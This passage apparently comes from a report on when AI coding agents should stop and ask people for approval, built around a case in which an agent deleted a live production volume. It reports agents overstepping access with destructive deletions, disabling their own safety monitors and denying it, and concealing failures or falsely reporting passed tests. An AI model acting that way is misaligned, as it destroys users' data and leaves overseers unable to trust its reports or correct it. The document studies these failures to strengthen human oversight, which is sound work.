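Agents asked for approval in only about one stop in nine. They offered a choice of approaches three times as often, so proposing options is already normal for these users. In about one stop in eight, they asked for credentials or access, having met the same kind of obstacle as the PocketOS agent.

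These figures show how often Claude asked, but not whether it asked at the right moments. Anthropic says Claude may have stopped unnecessarily or failed to stop when it should have. People interrupted most often to supply facts or corrections that Claude had not requested, so it may have missed chances to ask. Some of those corrections were probably for plain mistakes, which a question would not have prevented.

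A better test would give an agent pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. The instructions for the first task would specify which volume is out of use, and those for the second would omit this. A good agent would carry on with the first task and ask a question in the second. Counting questions alone would reward an agent that asks about everything.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Whether an agent should ask depends on what a mistake would cost and how likely the answer is to prevent it. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's planned action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the chance that the person's answer prevents the mistake, and *c* the cost of asking, including the wait. Ignoring the chance that the person refuses a good action, the agent should ask when

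*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose asking a question takes 10 minutes of work. An agent choosing a colour for a button has a 30% chance of picking one the user dislikes, which would take 5 minutes to fix. If the answer would prevent the mistake 90% of the time, asking saves an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × 5, or about 1.4 minutes, so the agent should just choose. Deleting a volume might have only a 2% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would lose 80 hours of work. If asking is again 90% effective, it saves about 86 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

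Asking helps much less if the developer answers carelessly. If the developer stopped a bad deletion only 13.6% of the time, the rate for Anthropic's testers, asking would save about 13 minutes, which barely makes up for the time it takes. Asking more questions may also lower *r* for later ones, as in Turan's model of a reviewer who gets tired.

Making the action reversible can help more than improving the question. If the developer could restore the volume in 30 minutes, asking would save about half a minute. The agent could then delete the volume and report it afterwards, provided someone would notice a mistake while it could still be undone. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* describes a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

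### Why an agent's own account is not enough

According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An overseer who had only asked the agent would have received a false answer, whatever the reason for the denial. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents in two recent cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring.

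Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that conceal failures in their reports and whose stated reasoning does not reflect what drove their actions. Agents can also misreport a tool's output, for example by saying that a test passed when it did not run.

An agent can also mislead people without concealing anything. If the PocketOS agent had mistakenly thought the volume was part of staging, an honest request would have been "May the agent delete an unused staging volume?", and the developer would probably have agreed. An agent can report only the problems it detects, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

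An agent's confession deserves more weight than its denial. An innocent agent will deny wrongdoing, but an agent hiding wrongdoing may deny it too, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence. An innocent agent has less reason to confess to deleting a file it never touched. But agents sometimes invent events, so the overseer should check confessions too.

The check should use records that the agent can't change. A cloud provider's log of deletions meets this standard if the agent has no access to the log's settings, but a summary the agent writes at the end does not. Developers often rely on weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both could contain the same misunderstanding.

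### A message for the database case

The PocketOS agent could have sent the following message if it had stopped before the deletion. The volume's name, the times, the records and the figures are made up. Separate software, which the agent can't edit, copies the evidence from the original records and adds it to the agent's text.

> **Decision needed: V-31 may hold live customer data**
>
> The agent's task is to fix a login failure in staging, the cause of which is still unknown. It planned to delete storage volume V-31 and create a new one. It has not deleted or changed anything.
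>
> **Evidence that V-31 serves production:** Yesterday's deployment settings connect V-31 to the production service (line 12, attached). The production log shows that a customer booking reached V-31 at 14:06 (attached).
>
> **Evidence against:** The volume is labelled "staging-old".
>
> **Confidence:** In 38 of 40 earlier cases with both kinds of evidence, the volume was live.
>
> **Backup:** The agent has not checked whether a recent backup exists outside V-31.
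>
> **The options, in no order of preference, are to:**
>
> - give the agent a new staging login, which you can cancel at any time
> - let the agent create a separate volume for staging, which you can delete later
> - let the agent delete V-31, which takes effect at once, and there may be no way to recover the data
> - tell the agent to do something else
>
> **Separate issue:** In an unrelated file, the agent found an access token that can delete any volume in the account. The agent has not used it. Cancelling it may interrupt other services, but you can issue a new one.
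>
> **Deadline:** The agent needs a decision by 17:00, when the staging tests start. Waiting does not endanger the data.
>
> **If nobody answers:** The agent will leave V-31 and the token alone and continue with work that needs neither. At 16:00, this message will also go to the engineer on call.

Including the evidence has the best support, because showing people evidence without a verdict worked well in the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Le and colleagues. Stating what the agent has not checked is meant to limit selective reporting. The support for this is an argument, since neither experiment tested it.

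The findings on showing people an AI's confidence are mixed. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from seeing their aid's current confidence, but Jain and colleagues' participants became worse at catching the fact-checker's mistakes when they saw its verdict and confidence. As a compromise, the message includes the agent's track record on one factual claim, that the volume is live, and leaves out the agent's confidence in any of the options. A company could use this approach only after collecting enough checked cases.

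The evidence for including options is weaker because Kawamoto and colleagues' finding in favour of recommendations did not come from a randomised comparison. Lists can also mislead people. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong rankings. Leaving the options unranked and adding "something else" as a choice may help, but Shi and colleagues found that people also chose badly from three answers in random order.

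The notes on reversibility, the deadline and the default rest on judgement and the reasoning above about consequences. None of the experiments in the previous sections varied them. The default would not suit every case. Waiting is right for V-31 because a delay would lose some working time, while a wrong deletion could destroy the company's data. If the agent were restarting a service that customers needed, waiting could do more harm than acting.

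The message is also long, at more than 250 words. A developer who received fifty of these a day would soon stop reading them, so this form suits only rare and serious decisions. For a routine question, the agent could send the first paragraph and the options, with a link to the rest.

### Asking about plans or about single actions

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, though this doesn't prove that they review plans more carefully. Reviewing a plan also wouldn't have revealed the deletion in the database case. The agent's plan would have been to fix something in staging, and it turned to deletion only after its credentials failed.

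Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the steps in it. The agent would ask again before doing anything irreversible, using access it wasn't given for the task, or departing from the plan in a way that affected other people's work. Developers who rely on the plan to know what the agent will do would then hear about these exceptions.

Such questions might be fairly rare. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would stop about four times. However, a Claude model made these classifications from individual actions. An agent can also mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one, as may have happened at PocketOS. Anthropic advises regulators against requiring approval of every action, which it thinks would add friction without necessarily making agents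 safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its study of professional testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands, supports it.

Some users of auto mode already make exceptions of this kind. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic. At the self-driving company Nuro, Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, at the health company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when the agent is working on production infrastructure. All three exceptions guard against mistakes that can't be fully undone, such as sending a bad message or causing an outage. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so they may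 not be typical.

### Who should receive the message

The person who set the task is usually best able to answer questions about what they meant, but they may not be the right person to decide about V-31. A developer working on staging may not know what the production database contains, or may have no authority over it. The agent should then also send the message to whoever is responsible for the database, and name one recipient as the person who decides. If the message goes to a whole team and names nobody, each member may assume someone else will answer.

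The recipient also has to be available. Zhou told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If it had asked a question at midnight, it would have waited hours for an answer unless someone was on call. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a tool that automatically approved about 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack for review. A company that runs agents overnight could set up something similar and add a second recipient in case the first doesn't reply. Most questions could wait until morning if the agent had other work to do.

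When several agents work together, an agent with a concern should raise it directly with the person rather than rely on another agent to pass it on. Mitchell and colleagues note that multi-agent systems can fail because one agent doesn't give another the information it needs. A coordinating agent might summarise "V-31 may hold live data" as "minor storage issue", and the developer would never see the evidence.

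Some concerns are about the person giving the agent instructions. If a developer tells an agent to switch off the company's monitoring, asking that developer for permission achieves little because the developer has already given it. The company should decide in advance who receives reports of such concerns, perhaps its security team, and tell both its staff and the agent. Without such a channel, an agent that detects a problem can only object to the developer, refuse, carry on or find its own way to alert someone.

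It is risky for an agent to write to a regulator or a customer on its own initiative. An agent sees only part of an organisation and may not know that the security team has approved a test, and the company can't take back a mistaken accusation. The agent would also be sending the kind of message that Zhou and Magnussen insist on reviewing. With an internal channel, someone who knows about the test can close the report before it harms anyone. The channel can also keep its own record of each report, so the security team doesn't have to rely on the agent's later account.
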